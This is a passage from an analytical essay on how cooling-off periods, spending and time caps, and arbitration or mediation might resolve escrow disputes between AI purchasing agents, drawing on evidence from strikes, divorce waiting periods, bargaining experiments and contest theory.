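The clearest effect was on pay. Cramton and colleagues calculate that for each week of cooling-off, unions lost about $2.6 million per contract in 1993 Canadian dollars and employers gained about the same. Strike costs fell by only $0.04 million, which was not statistically significant. The pause seems to have moved money to the side that was content with the old contract, although it was meant to be neutral. The theory predicted a small fall in pay because a few strikes would not happen, but the estimated fall of 4 per cent looks too large for that.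 Employers may have used the time to prepare. The pay estimate compares each group of workers with itself over time, so it depends on the provinces that changed their rules. Anything else that changed there at the same time could also have affected pay.

The paper suggests that the pause didn't prevent more strikes because employers and unions already adopt helpful procedures voluntarily, so requiring those procedures adds little. *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strike Activity and Wage Settlements* (Campolieti, Hebdon and Dachis, 2014) also found that bargaining laws had no significant effect on how often strikes occurred in Canada between 1978 and 2008, though it looked at a wider set of laws.

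An older Canadian law shows how hard it can be to enforce a pause. The Industrial Disputes Investigation Act of 1907 banned strikes and lockouts in mines and public utilities until a board had investigated and reported. *Operation of the Industrial Disputes Investigation Act of Canada* (Squires, 1918) quotes the deputy labour minister, who wrote in 1916 that a considerable number of strikes, especially in mining, had gone ahead without a board. Ministers left enforcement to others, and the courts had decided only eight or ten cases.

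Sir George Askwith, a British official who studied the Act in 1912, thought its value lay in the investigation, whether or not strikes were banned. The board let the public learn what the dispute was about and introduced "an element of calm judgment" from outside. Victor Clark, an American investigator, argued that even unenforced penalties restrained both sides in prominent disputes, because open defiance would lose them public sympathy. An AI agent that can discard its identity has less to fear from public opinion. Ministers had no direct way to keep miners at work, but an escrow custodian can enforce a pause on payments by withholding the money.

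### Divorces and unfair offers

Divorce provides better evidence that people change their minds during a pause. Before 2005, South Korean couples who agreed to divorce could usually do so within a day. The Seoul family court then imposed a wait of one week, later extended to three, and other courts followed at different times. In 2008 a national law set the wait at three months for couples with young children and one month for others.

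*Projection Bias in Divorce* (Lee, 2010), an early draft, compared 54 courts before and after they adopted a waiting period. Completed divorces fell by about 4.7 per cent, but filings did not change significantly. If the wait had deterred couples merely by being a nuisance, filings should have fallen too. The published version, *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee, 2013), reports the same pattern. *Between Calm and Passion* (Wie and Kim, 2015) found that more couples cancelled their filings.

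The draft attributes the result to projection bias, a tendency to assume that one's present feelings will last. But the same pattern would appear if couples learned something new during the wait. Part of Lee's case for projection bias is suggestive at best: the effect was large in summer and absent in winter, while the flow of new information should not depend on the season.

Divorces fell by about 20 per cent after the national law took effect, but some couples probably only postponed their divorces. The data end about six months later, and couples with children had to wait for three of those months.

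Divorce also differs from the escrow dispute because a couple who cancel their filing return to a marriage that may still work, while A and B are left with a locked account.

A negotiation experiment comes closer to A and B's situation. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, recruited 1,250 people online to play a version of the ultimatum game. One player proposed a split of ten units, either 5–5 or 8–2 in the proposer's favour. The other player, the responder, could accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Some pairs played for cash, at one euro per unit. Others played for lottery tickets worth one euro each on average, with a small chance of winning 500 euros. The experimenters emailed each responder 24 hours later to offer a chance to change the decision.

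Among the 112 people who were offered 2 of the 10 lottery tickets, refusals fell from 27.7 to 20.5 per cent. Eleven people switched to accepting and three to refusing. Most of the eleven said, in effect, that two tickets were better than none. Among the 94 who were offered 2 euros in cash, refusals fell only from 42.6 to 39.4 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. Both groups reported similar levels of anger. The paper concludes that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high.

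There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The responders didn't know they would have a second chance until they had made their first decision, whereas parties under a standing rule would know in advance. Also, no group reconsidered immediately, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a night's sleep from the effect of being asked again.

A pause that makes people accept unfair offers also makes those offers more profitable, so agents that learn from their results would make more of them. With lottery tickets, the 8–2 offer earned the proposer an average of about 5.8 tickets on the responders' initial decisions and 6.4 on their final ones, while an even split earned about 5.

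### Trading halts and the rush before a pause

Stock markets already impose pauses on software. When a price moves too far too fast, an exchange stops trading for several minutes, and the programs that place many of the orders have to stop too. The halt gives people time to check for faulty orders and find out why the price moved, which is useful even though the programs don't need to calm down.

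The main worry about trading halts is the magnet effect, in which trading speeds up as a halt approaches. This can speed up the fall in price that the halt was designed to slow. Suppose a fund plans to sell this afternoon, and the price is nearly low enough to stop trading. If the fund waits, it may be stuck with its shares, so it sells now. Other funds do the same, and their sales push the price down to the level that triggers the halt.

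China's experience in January 2016 seems to fit the idea that trading limits attract prices, but it doesn't prove it. Its exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved 5 per cent and for the rest of the day when it moved 7 per cent. On two of the first four trading days, prices fell through the first limit and reached the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule that week. Prices only get near a limit on days when they are already falling quickly, so they might have fallen just as fast without one. A convincing test would have to compare similar falls with and without a halt ahead.

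The Korean waiting periods produced a milder rush. Lee found that in the two months before a court introduced a waiting period, divorce filings rose by about 4 per cent of their average level. Completed divorces didn't rise significantly, which is odd because couples could still divorce within a day. Lee suggests this may be because the two sets of records were matched imperfectly.

A version of the magnet effect also appears in the escrow example. Suppose the custodian announces that a 24-hour pause will begin at hour 10. A and B go on losing 1 per hour during the pause, and neither can concede until it ends. If both concede at the last moment before it begins, they split the escrow. Let q be the chance that each agent concedes at that moment. Conceding then yields 50q on average. Staying wins 100 if the rival concedes and otherwise leads into a pause that costs 24, followed by a war of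 attrition worth nothing. The agent is equally willing to do either when

50q = 100q − 24(1 − q), hence q = 24/74, or about 32 per cent.

Nobody concedes before hour 10, because waiting until then is worth more. About 54 per cent of disputes then end at once. The rest last 84 hours on average, so the overall average is about 44 hours, compared with 50 without the rule. The rush helps a little in this model because the parties are rushing to concede. It would do harm if they were rushing to empty an account or file a hundred motions. A custodian could weaken the rush by starting the pause at an unpredictable time.

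### Agents that do not calm down

The studies of strikes, divorce and bargaining above all concern people. Whether their findings apply to AI agents depends on why the pause helped.

Of the benefits of a cooling-off period, fading anger is the least likely to carry over to AI agents. An agent trained on human negotiations may refuse a 20 per cent share just as an angry person would, but if the model, its instructions and the facts are the same after 24 hours, it is as likely to refuse as before.

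A second decision can still differ from the first, because most language models choose their words partly at random. If 100 agents each have a 40 per cent chance of refusing an offer every time they are asked, about 40 refuse the first time. When all 100 are asked again, about 24 switch to accepting and 24 to refusing, so the number of refusals stays about the same. If the rule lets only the 40 refusers reconsider, about 16 still refuse. The custodian could get the same drop by asking again after one second, though it could look like an effect of cooling off. An agent that knows about the second chance can also refuse the first time to see whether a better offer comes.

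New information should help AI agents at least as much as it helps people, if the pause is long enough for it to arrive. Agents may need only seconds to read a delivery record, but the carrier may need two days to produce it. The custodian should therefore make the pause long enough for the slowest relevant source to respond, and end it early if all the information arrives sooner.

The best argument for pausing AI agents is probably that their owners could review a dispute and end it before the agents have spent what it is worth. The Canadian data offer indirect support. Cramton and colleagues found that laws requiring a vote of union members before a strike reduced the chance of one by about 7 percentage points, a statistically significant effect. They interpret this as a sign that some union leaders were calling strikes that most members didn't want. An AI agent may similarly be pursuing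 a claim that its owner would drop. If so, requiring the owner to decide whether to continue should work better than a pause alone.

Human review can bring anger into a dispute that had none, because an owner may reject an 8–2 split that the agent was ready to accept. Owners also have limited time. If 200 of a firm's disputes pause on the same day and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews will take about 33 hours in total. A hostile agent could open disputes to create that backlog, so it makes sense to save review for the disputes with the most at stake.

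The custodian also has to decide what happens if an owner doesn't reply. If the custodian gives A the escrow when B's owner doesn't reply, A will start disputes while B's owner is asleep. If the custodian splits the money equally, both sides have a reason to wait for the split, as they did with the guaranteed payment at hour 30. Letting the dispute resume where it stopped is safer, though the pause then achieves nothing.

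A platform could measure these effects separately by asking some agents to reconsider immediately, some after a delay, and some after a delay and with new facts or an owner's decision. If it can't assign disputes to these groups at random, it could introduce the pause for some types of dispute and compare them with the rest. Campolieti (2023), in *An event study analysis of the effects of collective bargaining legislation*, applied that design to the 1907 Act, comparing industries the Act covered with those it didn't.

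### Designing the pause

The effect of a cooling-off period depends largely on what it freezes. Suppose the escrow dispute opens with a 24-hour pause, during which the custodian covers A's and B's costs. Without new information or human review, the agents then resume exactly where they were, so the average dispute grows from 50 hours to 74 and the competitor's income rises from 150 to 222. If A and B instead keep paying their own costs and can concede at any time, the pause is the same as ordinary waiting, and the average stays at 50 hours. A sensible rule would freeze harmful steps, such as new motions and withdrawals, but let the agents keep exchanging offers. It should also stop either side from collecting income that depends on the dispute staying open.

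The 1907 Act dealt with part of this problem. While a board was considering a dispute, neither side could change wages or hours. A party that used the procedure to keep conditions unjustly in place through delay could be penalized. The motive is hard to prove, though, because an agent that wants delay would make the same request as one that wants advice from its owner.

If either disputant can call a pause at any time, the one that gains from delay will call it often. In consultations in 2022 and 2023, Employment and Social Development Canada heard complaints that employers can delay the right to strike by abusing the process for deciding which work must continue during a strike. A pause that starts automatically, such as at the hundredth motion, is harder to abuse in this way, but an agent can predict it and rush to act first.

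A compromise is to give each side one short pause free and charge for any more. The price has to exceed what the pause is worth to the agent. An agent that makes a net 3 per hour from the status quo gains 72 from an extra 24 hours, so the price must be above 72, or above 144 if the competitor shares its own gain. If the custodian already imposes delay charges, the side that asks for an extra pause should also pay both sides' charges while it lasts. Otherwise A could call a pause to avoid its own charges or increase B's.

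The custodian should count pauses per disputed sum of money, allowing one free pause for each position on who should get it. If it counted pauses per account, A could get more free pauses by creating new identities. If it counted them per claim, A could get another free pause by withdrawing its claim and filing it again.

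## Do caps on escalation reduce the total cost?

A cap sets an upper limit on escalation, while a cooling-off period postpones it. A cap can limit what each side spends or does, for example to a hundred motions, or how long the dispute lasts. Neither kind limits all of the harm, because agents under a spending cap can still keep a dispute open for months, and agents with ten hours left can file as many motions as they would otherwise have filed in fifty hours. In some plausible cases, a spending cap even raises total spending, and a shorter time limit makes a dispute longer.

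### The dollar auction

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes a game in which bidders can end up spending more than the prize is worth. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B has bid a dollar. A loses 95 cents if it stops, but only 5 cents if it bids $1.05 and B stops. B then faces the same choice, and the rules set no limit on the bidding. Shubik, who recommended playing the game at parties, reported that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon (Conversable Economist, *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game*, 2011).

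In theory, a fixed budget can end a dollar auction after one bid. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, considered two bidders who bid in multiples of five cents and have equal budgets, for example $2.50 each. A bidder will raise its own bid by up to 95 cents to win the dollar, because it ends up at least 5 cents better off than if it dropped out. So a bidder that has reached $1.55 would go to $2.50 if challenged, which the rival can't top. The first bidder to reach $1.55 therefore effectively wins. By the same reasoning, a bidder at 60 cents would go to $1.55 if challenged, so the first bidder should open with 60 cents. The second would need to bid $1.55 to be safe, which is more than the dollar is worth, so it drops out.

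The whole contest costs 60 cents. If each bidder has $2.85, the right opening bid is 95 cents, but if each has $2.90, it is 5 cents. In this model, a known limit prevents escalation whether it is high or low, but its exact size determines how much the first bidder gains.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. O'Neill ruled out threats and collusion. *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, by Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, notes that Leininger found escalation in 1989 when bidders can randomise, and that Demange found it in 1992 when they are unsure of each other's strength. It also finds that if each bidder cares at least as much about the other's loss as about its own profit, one spends its whole budget b and the other spends b minus the prize. With budgets of $2.50 each, they pay a total of $4 for a dollar. Two purchasing agents whose owners are competitors might have such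 preferences. A lower cap does help when bidders are this spiteful, since a limit of $1.50 each would reduce the total to $2.

### When a spending cap raises the total

In the dollar auction, each side sees the other's bid and can respond. If A and B each prepare a single submission without seeing the other's, they are in an all-pay auction, where the loser pays too. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) uses this model to examine whether limits on political contributions reduce lobbyists' total spending.

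Suppose A and B are competing for a delivery slot that is worth 100 to A and 40 to B, and both know this. B will never spend more than 40, so A could win for certain by spending 40. In equilibrium A does a little better than that on cost: it picks a sum at random between 0 and 40, which averages 20. This discourages B, which spends nothing 60 per cent of the time and 8 on average. With v₁ for the higher value and v₂ for the lower, the expected total is

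v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₁) = 28.

Suppose the custodian caps spending at 19 and tosses a coin if the two sides tie. If B spends 19, A can't outspend it, so B gets at least an even chance of a slot it values at 40. Both sides therefore spend 19, and the total rises from 28 to 38. With any cap m below half of B's value, both sides spend the cap, for a total of 2m, so only caps under 14 bring the total below 28. A cap between 20 and 40 leaves the total at 28, because the agents bid the cap more often and amounts just below it less often.

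| Cap on each side | Total spending | A's chance of winning | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or between 20 and 40 | 28 | 80% | 60 | 0 |
| 19 | 38 | 50% | 31 | 1 |
| 14 | 28 | 50% | 36 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 50% | 46 | 16 |

Every cap below 20 helps B and hurts A, so A would not agree to one. A cap can also leave the two worse off in total even though they spend less. A cap of 10 cuts their combined spending by 8, but the side that values the slot less then wins it half the time instead of a fifth of the time, which reduces the average value they get from the slot by 18. Only caps below 5 leave A and B better off in total.

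That loss matters less if B's 40 understates the strength of its claim. Che and Gale give the example of a company facing a large group of consumers, each of whom leaves the lobbying to the others. A cap may then benefit society by giving the consumers a better chance. An AI agent with a just claim but a small budget is in a similar position to the consumers.

A third claimant makes it harder to choose a cap that won't raise the total. Suppose C values the slot at 36. Without a cap, C stays out and the total is still 28. With a cap of 11, a one-in-three chance of winning is worth 12 to C, so all three spend 11 and the total rises to 33.

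### How general the result is

A cap can raise the total cost when the two sides value the prize unequally. If a delivery slot is worth 100 to both, they spend a total of 100 without a cap, and any cap below 50 per side reduces that total. Two sides are more likely to place equal value on cash in escrow than on a delivery slot.

A custodian usually has to set one cap for many disputes before it knows what each is worth to the parties. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap may raise spending in a particular contest but always lowers expected spending before the values are known. For example, suppose half of all disputes are worth 100 to both sides, and half are worth 100 to one side and 40 to the other. A cap of 19 per side raises combined spending from 28 to 38 in the unequal disputes but lowers it from 100 to 38 in the equal ones, so the average falls from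 64 to 38.

Olszewski and Siegel (2016) show in *Bid Caps in Contests* that with many contestants and prizes, a cap that restricts anyone always lowers total spending, provided that costs rise in proportion to spending. With two unequal sides, a slightly lower cap can make the weaker side switch from usually spending nothing to always spending the maximum. This sudden switch doesn't happen in a large contest, because everyone faces nearly the same competition. The risk that a cap raises total spending is therefore in contests between a few unequal rivals, and many disputes are of this kind.

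A cap's effect on total spending also depends on the rule for ties. *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) cites earlier work by Szech, who found that caps stop raising the total if the stronger side wins every tie. If the weaker side wins most ties, the total can rise even further. In the delivery-slot example, a cap of about 28.6 and a rule that gives B five ties in seven would produce total spending of about 57, twice the amount without a cap. A custodian that wants to protect weaker claimants might well combine a cap with a tie rule that favors them, which could greatly increase total spending. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006) considers a decision-maker who already prefers one side's position. The cap then helps the preferred side, whether it is strong or weak, and tightening a cap that already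 restricts spending always reduces the expected total.

Evidence from people that caps raise total spending is weaker than the theory. Spending on US congressional campaigns doubled in real terms between 1976 and 1992, after Congress had limited contributions, but Che and Gale point out that other things changed in those years. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues tested the prediction on 240 people in Bonn, with a prize worth 180 to one player and 60 to the other. In theory, a cap of 29 on each bid should have raised total spending from 40 to 58. The totals were 45.7 without the cap and 45.4 with it. The weaker players raised their average bid from 12.4 to 20.2, as predicted, but the stronger ones cut theirs from 33.3 to 25.2. About a fifth of the weaker players' bids under the cap were zero, although bidding the maximum would have earned them more. An AI agent that calculates its best reply might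 follow the theory more closely, but only bidding experiments with AI agents can settle this.

### Time limits

A time limit needs a rule for what happens when time runs out. Suppose the custodian splits the escrow evenly at the limit, as in the earlier example of a payment at hour 30. Once fewer than V/(2c) = 50 hours remain, neither agent concedes, because waiting for the split is worth more than conceding, whatever the rival does.

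If the limit is 10 hours, the agents are in that final stretch from the start, so the dispute lasts exactly 10 hours. If it is 60 hours, each agent concedes at the usual rate of 0.01 per hour for the first 10 hours and then stops conceding. About 18 per cent of disputes end early and the other 82 per cent last the full 60 hours. The average is still 50, because each agent again expects to gain nothing. The table covers the case where A and B are alike and neither expects the other to quit at once.

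| Time limit | Disputes that reach it | Average length | Running costs of the pair | Each agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 hours | 100 | 0 |
| 100 hours | 37% | 50 hours | 100 | 0 |
| 60 hours | 82% | 50 hours | 100 | 0 |
| 50 hours | 100% | 50 hours | 100 | 0 |
| 30 hours | 100% | 30 hours | 60 | 20 |
| 10 hours | 100% | 10 hours | 20 | 40 |

A generous time limit prevents the longest disputes but makes moderately long ones more common. With a 100-hour limit, 37 per cent of disputes last 100 hours, compared with 14 per cent without a limit.

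The result changes when the sides are unequal. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* explains that equilibria in which both sides wear each other down are most likely to exist when the sides are alike or the contest has no end date. Suppose the dispute costs A 1 per hour and B 2 per hour, and the limit is 60 hours. After hour 10, A is sure to wait for the split, because waiting costs it less than the 50 it will receive. B would have to spend almost 100 to collect its 50, so it would quit then. A can foresee this and won't quit earlier, so B has no reason to stay and gives up at the start. A takes the whole escrow at no cost. With a 20-hour limit, B pays 40 to collect 50, so both sides wait. The shorter limit therefore leads to a 20-hour dispute that costs the pair 60, which the longer limit would have avoided, although B gains 10 instead of nothing.

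Agents that can exchange offers may settle before the limit. With a limit of 10 hours and equal costs, each can get 40 by waiting, so neither will accept less. They only have to agree on a split between 40–60 and 60–40, a much smaller range than the whole escrow.

Setting the limit at zero would make false claims more profitable. An automatic split pays anyone who files a claim, so an agent with no right to the money would gain 40 by filing one under a 10-hour limit and 50 under a limit of zero. The custodian could instead confiscate the escrow when time runs out, so that an agent can't collect on a false claim simply by waiting. But with a 10-hour limit, agents that can't agree on a split would then lose the money in about 82 per cent of disputes. The custodian could also ask an arbitrator to decide, in which case how long the agents are willing to wait depends on what they expect the arbitrator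 to award.

### Ways around a cap

Disputants can shift their efforts to something the cap doesn't cover. *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Kaplan and Wettstein's (2006) comment on Che and Gale's paper, gives several examples. The University of Oregon kept to strict rules on recruiting college athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room. British football clubs under a salary cap reportedly paid players with cash in brown envelopes. Pastine and Pastine (2013) model American campaign finance, where a limit on direct "hard money" donations leaves donors free to give "soft money", which costs more to provide the same value to a politician. An AI agent limited to a hundred motions could write longer ones or file complaints on another platform.

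Kaplan and Wettstein show that if both sides can get round a cap at the same extra cost, capped spending falls but the total cost stays the same. Each side in effect chooses how much to pay in total, and the side that pays more still wins. In the delivery-slot example, the total cost remains 28 and A still wins 80 per cent of the time. This loophole makes a cap of 19 less harmful than a strict cap of 19, but it also means that a cap of 10 saves nothing.

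The type of penalty also affects the total cost. *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale's (2006) reply, considers sides with different costs of raising money. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both sides, but each unit of spending costs A 1 and B 2 because B's owner has to borrow. Without a cap, their formula gives an expected total cost of 50. A cap of 20 with a fine of 1 for every unit above it leaves the total at 50, since B also has to borrow to pay the fine and A keeps its advantage. If the penalty is instead a suspension that costs either side 1 for every unit above the cap, A's relative advantage shrinks, the contest becomes closer and the total rises to 60. Fines also give the custodian money it can use.

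Software can split its activity among several identities especially easily. Suppose the cap is 10 per account and the custodian draws lots among the accounts that tie. If A opens a second account and spends another 10 through it, A wins two times in three and its expected gain rises from 40 to 46.7. B still has a reason to take part, so total spending is 30, more than without a cap. In this example, a second account is profitable whenever the cap is below 16.7, which includes every cap low enough to reduce spending. If the custodian adds up the efforts of accounts that support the same claim, A wins without a lottery because its two accounts outspend B's one.

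*Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* provides some evidence that caps increase the number of participants. US state laws limiting contributions by political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money, led to more committees. The paper's explanation is that a moderate cap strengthens a lobby's bargaining position with politicians, so more lobbies form. Existing donors splitting into more committees would also raise the number, but if that were the only cause, very strict caps would have raised it too, and they reduced it.

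An agent can also spend before the cap applies. If the limit of 19 starts when A files its claim, A can spend 30 on evidence beforehand and begin with a lead that B isn't allowed to close. B's best protection is to prepare early too, so the cap moves the spending to a time when there may not be a dispute.

### What enforcement requires

A platform can perfectly enforce a cap on the number of motions, because it can refuse any motion over the limit. It usually can't see how much computing time an agent used to write them. It therefore makes sense to cap the number and length of submissions instead of the computing time agents use. A cap on submissions also covers work done before the dispute, because evidence counts towards the limit when an agent files it, no matter when the agent prepared it.

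The level of the cap matters more when enforcement is perfect, because Che and Gale's finding that a cap can increase total spending depends on neither side being able to exceed it. A fine can be too weak to serve as a strict limit. After Israel's 1999 election, the winning candidate's party had to pay $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance law, but the election result stood. A custodian that wants a strict cap has to disregard anything above the limit when it decides. It should then set the cap well below half of what the prize is worth to the weaker side.

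A cap per account also requires the custodian to know which accounts belong to the same owner. For money in escrow, the custodian can mostly avoid this problem by accepting claims only from the parties named in the original order and giving each party one allowance. This doesn't work in an open contest for a delivery slot, which has no list of named parties. False identities do less to weaken time limits, because all the accounts in a dispute share one clock. As with free pauses, the custodian should tie that clock to the disputed sum, so that A can't restart it by filing its claim again.

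## When does binding arbitration end disputes, and when does it encourage them?

Caps and time limits don't determine who gets the escrow if the agents still disagree at the end. The custodian can refer that question to an arbitrator, a third party whose decision binds those who accepted its authority. An arbitrator can end every dispute that reaches it, but it can also encourage disputes. Agents that expect a good award have less reason to settle, and an agent with no real claim may file one in the hope of getting something.

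### What the arbitrator is allowed to award

*The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Disputes* (Currie and McConnell, 1992), a study of US public employees, defines two main kinds of compulsory arbitration. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any award. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a final offer and the arbitrator has to pick one.

Conventional arbitration ends disputes, but the prospect of it can stop the parties from settling on their own, a problem called the chilling effect. Suppose the arbitrator tends to split the difference. If A claims the whole escrow of 100 units and B offers A nothing, the arbitrator awards A 50. If A had come down to 60 during the negotiations while B stayed put, the award would have been 30. Every unit A concedes before the hearing reduces its award by half a unit, so A does better to open with an extreme claim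 and concede nothing. B has the same reason to hold firm.

Arbitration discourages concessions less if the arbitrator mostly follows its own view of the case. If the midpoint between the two parties' positions counts for a quarter of the award, conceding one unit reduces a party's award by an eighth of a unit. The effect disappears only when the positions have no influence on the award. A custodian can get close to that by keeping the negotiation record from the arbitrator, which is easier with software than with people, who may disclose it.

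Final-offer arbitration is meant to reward moderation, since an extreme offer will probably lose. It brings the two sides' offers closer but still leaves a gap between them. Suppose A asks for a and B offers A a smaller amount, b. The arbitrator has a fair award in mind and picks whichever offer is closer to it. A and B don't know that award, but both believe it is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation s.

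If A asks for one unit more, it gains that unit when it wins, which is half the time if the two offers are equally far from 50. But the midpoint between the offers also moves up by half a unit. This lowers A's chance of winning by 1/(2s√(2π)), and losing costs A the whole gap between the offers. A stops raising its demand when

1/2 = (a − b)/(2s√(2π)), hence a − b = s√(2π), or about 2.5s.

With s = 10, A asks for 62.5 and B offers 37.5, a gap of 25. With s = 4, the gap shrinks to 10. The offers are therefore closer together when the arbitrator is more predictable.

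Neither kind of arbitration gives the agents much reason to settle beforehand. If they agree about the arbitrator's likely view, each expects 50 under either rule. As in Fearon's example of war, both gain from settling only because they avoid the cost of a hearing, and if both are too optimistic, no settlement will seem better to both than a hearing. Publishing past awards should help by bringing their expectations closer together.

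Final-offer arbitration adds some risk. In the example with s = 10, an agent ends up 12.5 above or below the average, whereas awards from an arbitrator who chose the amount it thought fair would have a standard deviation of 10. An owner who dislikes risk might settle to avoid this risk. A firm whose agents handle thousands of disputes would mostly care about the average.

### Strikes and arbitration in the US public sector

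Currie and McConnell's data cover 1,005 contracts that US state and local governments negotiated between 1971 and 1986, nearly all for groups of at least 1,000 workers. About 7 per cent of the negotiations led to a strike. An arbitrator settled another 5 per cent, and legislation imposed a settlement in 5.5 per cent.

Some states had no rules for these negotiations. Employers didn't have to bargain, workers had no right to strike and nobody was available to resolve disputes. Strikes followed more than 13 per cent of negotiations there, compared with just under 10 per cent where strikes were legal. Currie and McConnell's main finding is that strikes in the states without rules also lasted longest and led to the most lost working days. Banning a fight without providing another way to end the dispute seems to be the worst choice.

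The study provides less evidence on which kind of arbitration to choose. Only 105 of the contracts fell under compulsory arbitration, 38 of them conventional and 67 final-offer. Police officers and firefighters were the most likely to have arbitration and rarely had the right to strike, so Currie and McConnell control for occupation and state to avoid mistaking differences between occupations for effects of the law. They also count an arbitrated settlement as a dispute, which seems right because it means bargaining failed. A law that makes it cheap to call an arbitrator can reduce strikes and still increase the number of disputes.

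### Why the best arbitrator lets some fights happen

These public employees had no legal way to avoid the arbitrator. An AI agent often does, for example by going to court or continuing to block the escrow, and it may refuse arbitration if it expects to win a fight. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) work out the best an arbitrator can do when both sides can refuse arbitration and fight instead.

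In the model, two sides dispute a prize, and each privately knows whether it is strong or weak. A fight destroys part of the prize, and a strong side can expect to get more of what remains than a weak one. The arbitrator privately asks each side how strong it is, then either imposes a split or lets them fight. For purchasing agents, the fight could be a lawsuit, and a strong agent could be one with good evidence.

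*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) gives a simple numerical example. Two agents dispute a prize worth 100, which fighting reduces to 70. If they are equally strong, each gets 35 from a fight. If one is strong and the other weak, the strong one gets all 70. When half of all agents are strong, a strong agent that doesn't know its rival's strength expects (70 + 35)/2 = 52.5 from fighting, so it will turn down a 50-50 split.

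The arbitrator therefore has to give strong agents more than weak ones, which gives weak agents an incentive to claim to be strong. The solution below comes from the formulas in Hörner and colleagues' paper. The last column shows what a mediator would do. A mediator is a third party that carries information and recommends terms but cannot impose them.

| What the agents report | Arbitrator | Mediator |
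|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 62.5–37.5 | 70–30 five times in eight, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | 50–50 half the time, otherwise a fight | 50–50 half the time, otherwise a fight |

A weak agent that tells the arbitrator the truth gets 50 from a weak rival and 37.5 from a strong one, an average of 43.75. If it claims to be strong, it gets 62.5 from a weak rival. Against a strong rival, it gets 50 half the time and nothing the other half, when the arbitrator steps aside. That also averages 43.75, so it has no reason to lie. If the arbitrator settled every dispute on these terms, a weak agent that lied would average 56.25, so every weak agent would lie.

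The arbitrator prevents 87.5 per cent of fights. The rest are all between two strong agents, who would both have been better off with an even split. The arbitrator knows this but must still let them fight. Hörner and colleagues show that if it can't commit to doing so, no arbitration scheme exists that both sides would agree to enter. A custodian can write that commitment into code, whereas a human arbitrator might find it hard to keep.

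In this range, arbitration works worse when strong agents are rarer, because a weak agent that claims to be strong is more likely to meet a weak rival and collect the larger share. If only a third of agents are strong, the arbitrator has to discourage such false claims by letting all pairs of strong agents fight, as well as a quarter of the pairs with one strong and one weak agent. The best arbitrator therefore keeps the peace in 78 per cent of disputes.

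### How a mediator can do as well

Hörner and colleagues' more surprising result is that a mediator can prevent exactly as many fights as an arbitrator, even though either side can reject its recommendation. (Research on coalitions also uses the word for a third party to which agents hand over their moves.)

The difficulty is that a strong agent won't accept 62.5 if it knows that its rival is weak, because fighting would bring 70. The mediator gets round this by keeping it in the dark. It sometimes recommends 70–30, which a strong agent has no reason to refuse, and sometimes 50–50. Since the mediator also recommends 50–50 to some strong pairs, a strong agent that receives this offer can't tell which kind of rival it faces. In the example, the rival is weak with probability 3/7 and strong with probability 4/7. Fighting is therefore worth

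(3/7) × 70 + (4/7) × 35 = 50,

exactly as much as the offer. Against a weak rival, the strong agent gets 62.5 on average, the same as under the arbitrator.

Two agents talking directly can't hide information in this way, because each has to tell the other how strong it is. In the example, they can avoid at most 80 per cent of fights. If they make demands without talking first, they can avoid at most 75 per cent in the version of the model discussed at the end of this section.

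With these payoffs, the mediator does better than direct talks only when between 40 and 57 per cent of agents are strong. Above 57 per cent, a strong agent is so likely to meet another that it will accept an even split anyway. Below 40 per cent, the best direct talks work as well as the mediator. The mediator also has to know roughly what share of agents are strong and how much agents lose by fighting, or it can't work out the right mix of recommendations.

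Whether a confidential mediator helps also depends on what the two sides are hiding. Hörner and colleagues point out that Fey and Ramsay found a mediator has no advantage over direct talks when each side's secret is its own cost of fighting. The rival's costs don't change what an agent would get from a fight, so hiding them achieves nothing. A mediator may therefore do no better than direct talks if A and B are hiding their running costs, but it is more useful if they are hiding evidence that would affect who wins.

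### When nobody has to fight

An arbitrator or mediator can prevent every fight only if the prize is large enough to give both sides what the strongest possible version of each would expect from fighting. This condition comes from Fey and Ramsay, and Liu (2021) extends it in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*.

A third party that never allows a fight has no way to punish a lie, so every agent will give whichever answer brings the largest share. Strong and weak agents therefore end up with the same expected amount. In the example, strong agents will refuse to take part unless that amount is at least 52.5. Two agents then need 105 in total, but the escrow contains only 100.

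The custodian could add the missing 5 from its fund of delay charges. Liu notes that a large enough subsidy always makes peace possible, though it may be too large to be practical. Here the subsidy would cost 5 per dispute but prevent an average loss of only 3.75, because 12.5 per cent of disputes would otherwise end in a fight that destroys 30. It is therefore worth paying only if an open dispute also harms other people. A custodian that adds money to disputed accounts will also probably see more disputes.

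Liu also considers leaders who don't bear the full cost of a war, a problem that also arises with the owners of AI agents. Suppose the strongest version of each agent has a 60 per cent chance of winning 100 and expects a fight to cost 15. Each needs 45 to stay out of the fight, so an escrow of 100 is enough. Now suppose vendors control both agents and bear only a fifth of the costs. Each vendor then expects to gain 57 from a fight, so no split of 100 can satisfy them both. Making whoever controls an agent pay for its fights can therefore do more to prevent them than improving the arbitrator.

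### What agents learn when arbitration fails

An agent can also enter arbitration mainly to learn about its rival. In the example, the arbitrator lets the agents fight only when both have said they are strong, so each knows its rival's strength when the fight begins. Hörner and colleagues treat the result of a fight as fixed, so this knowledge changes nothing in their model. In a real dispute, it could change how long each side holds out.

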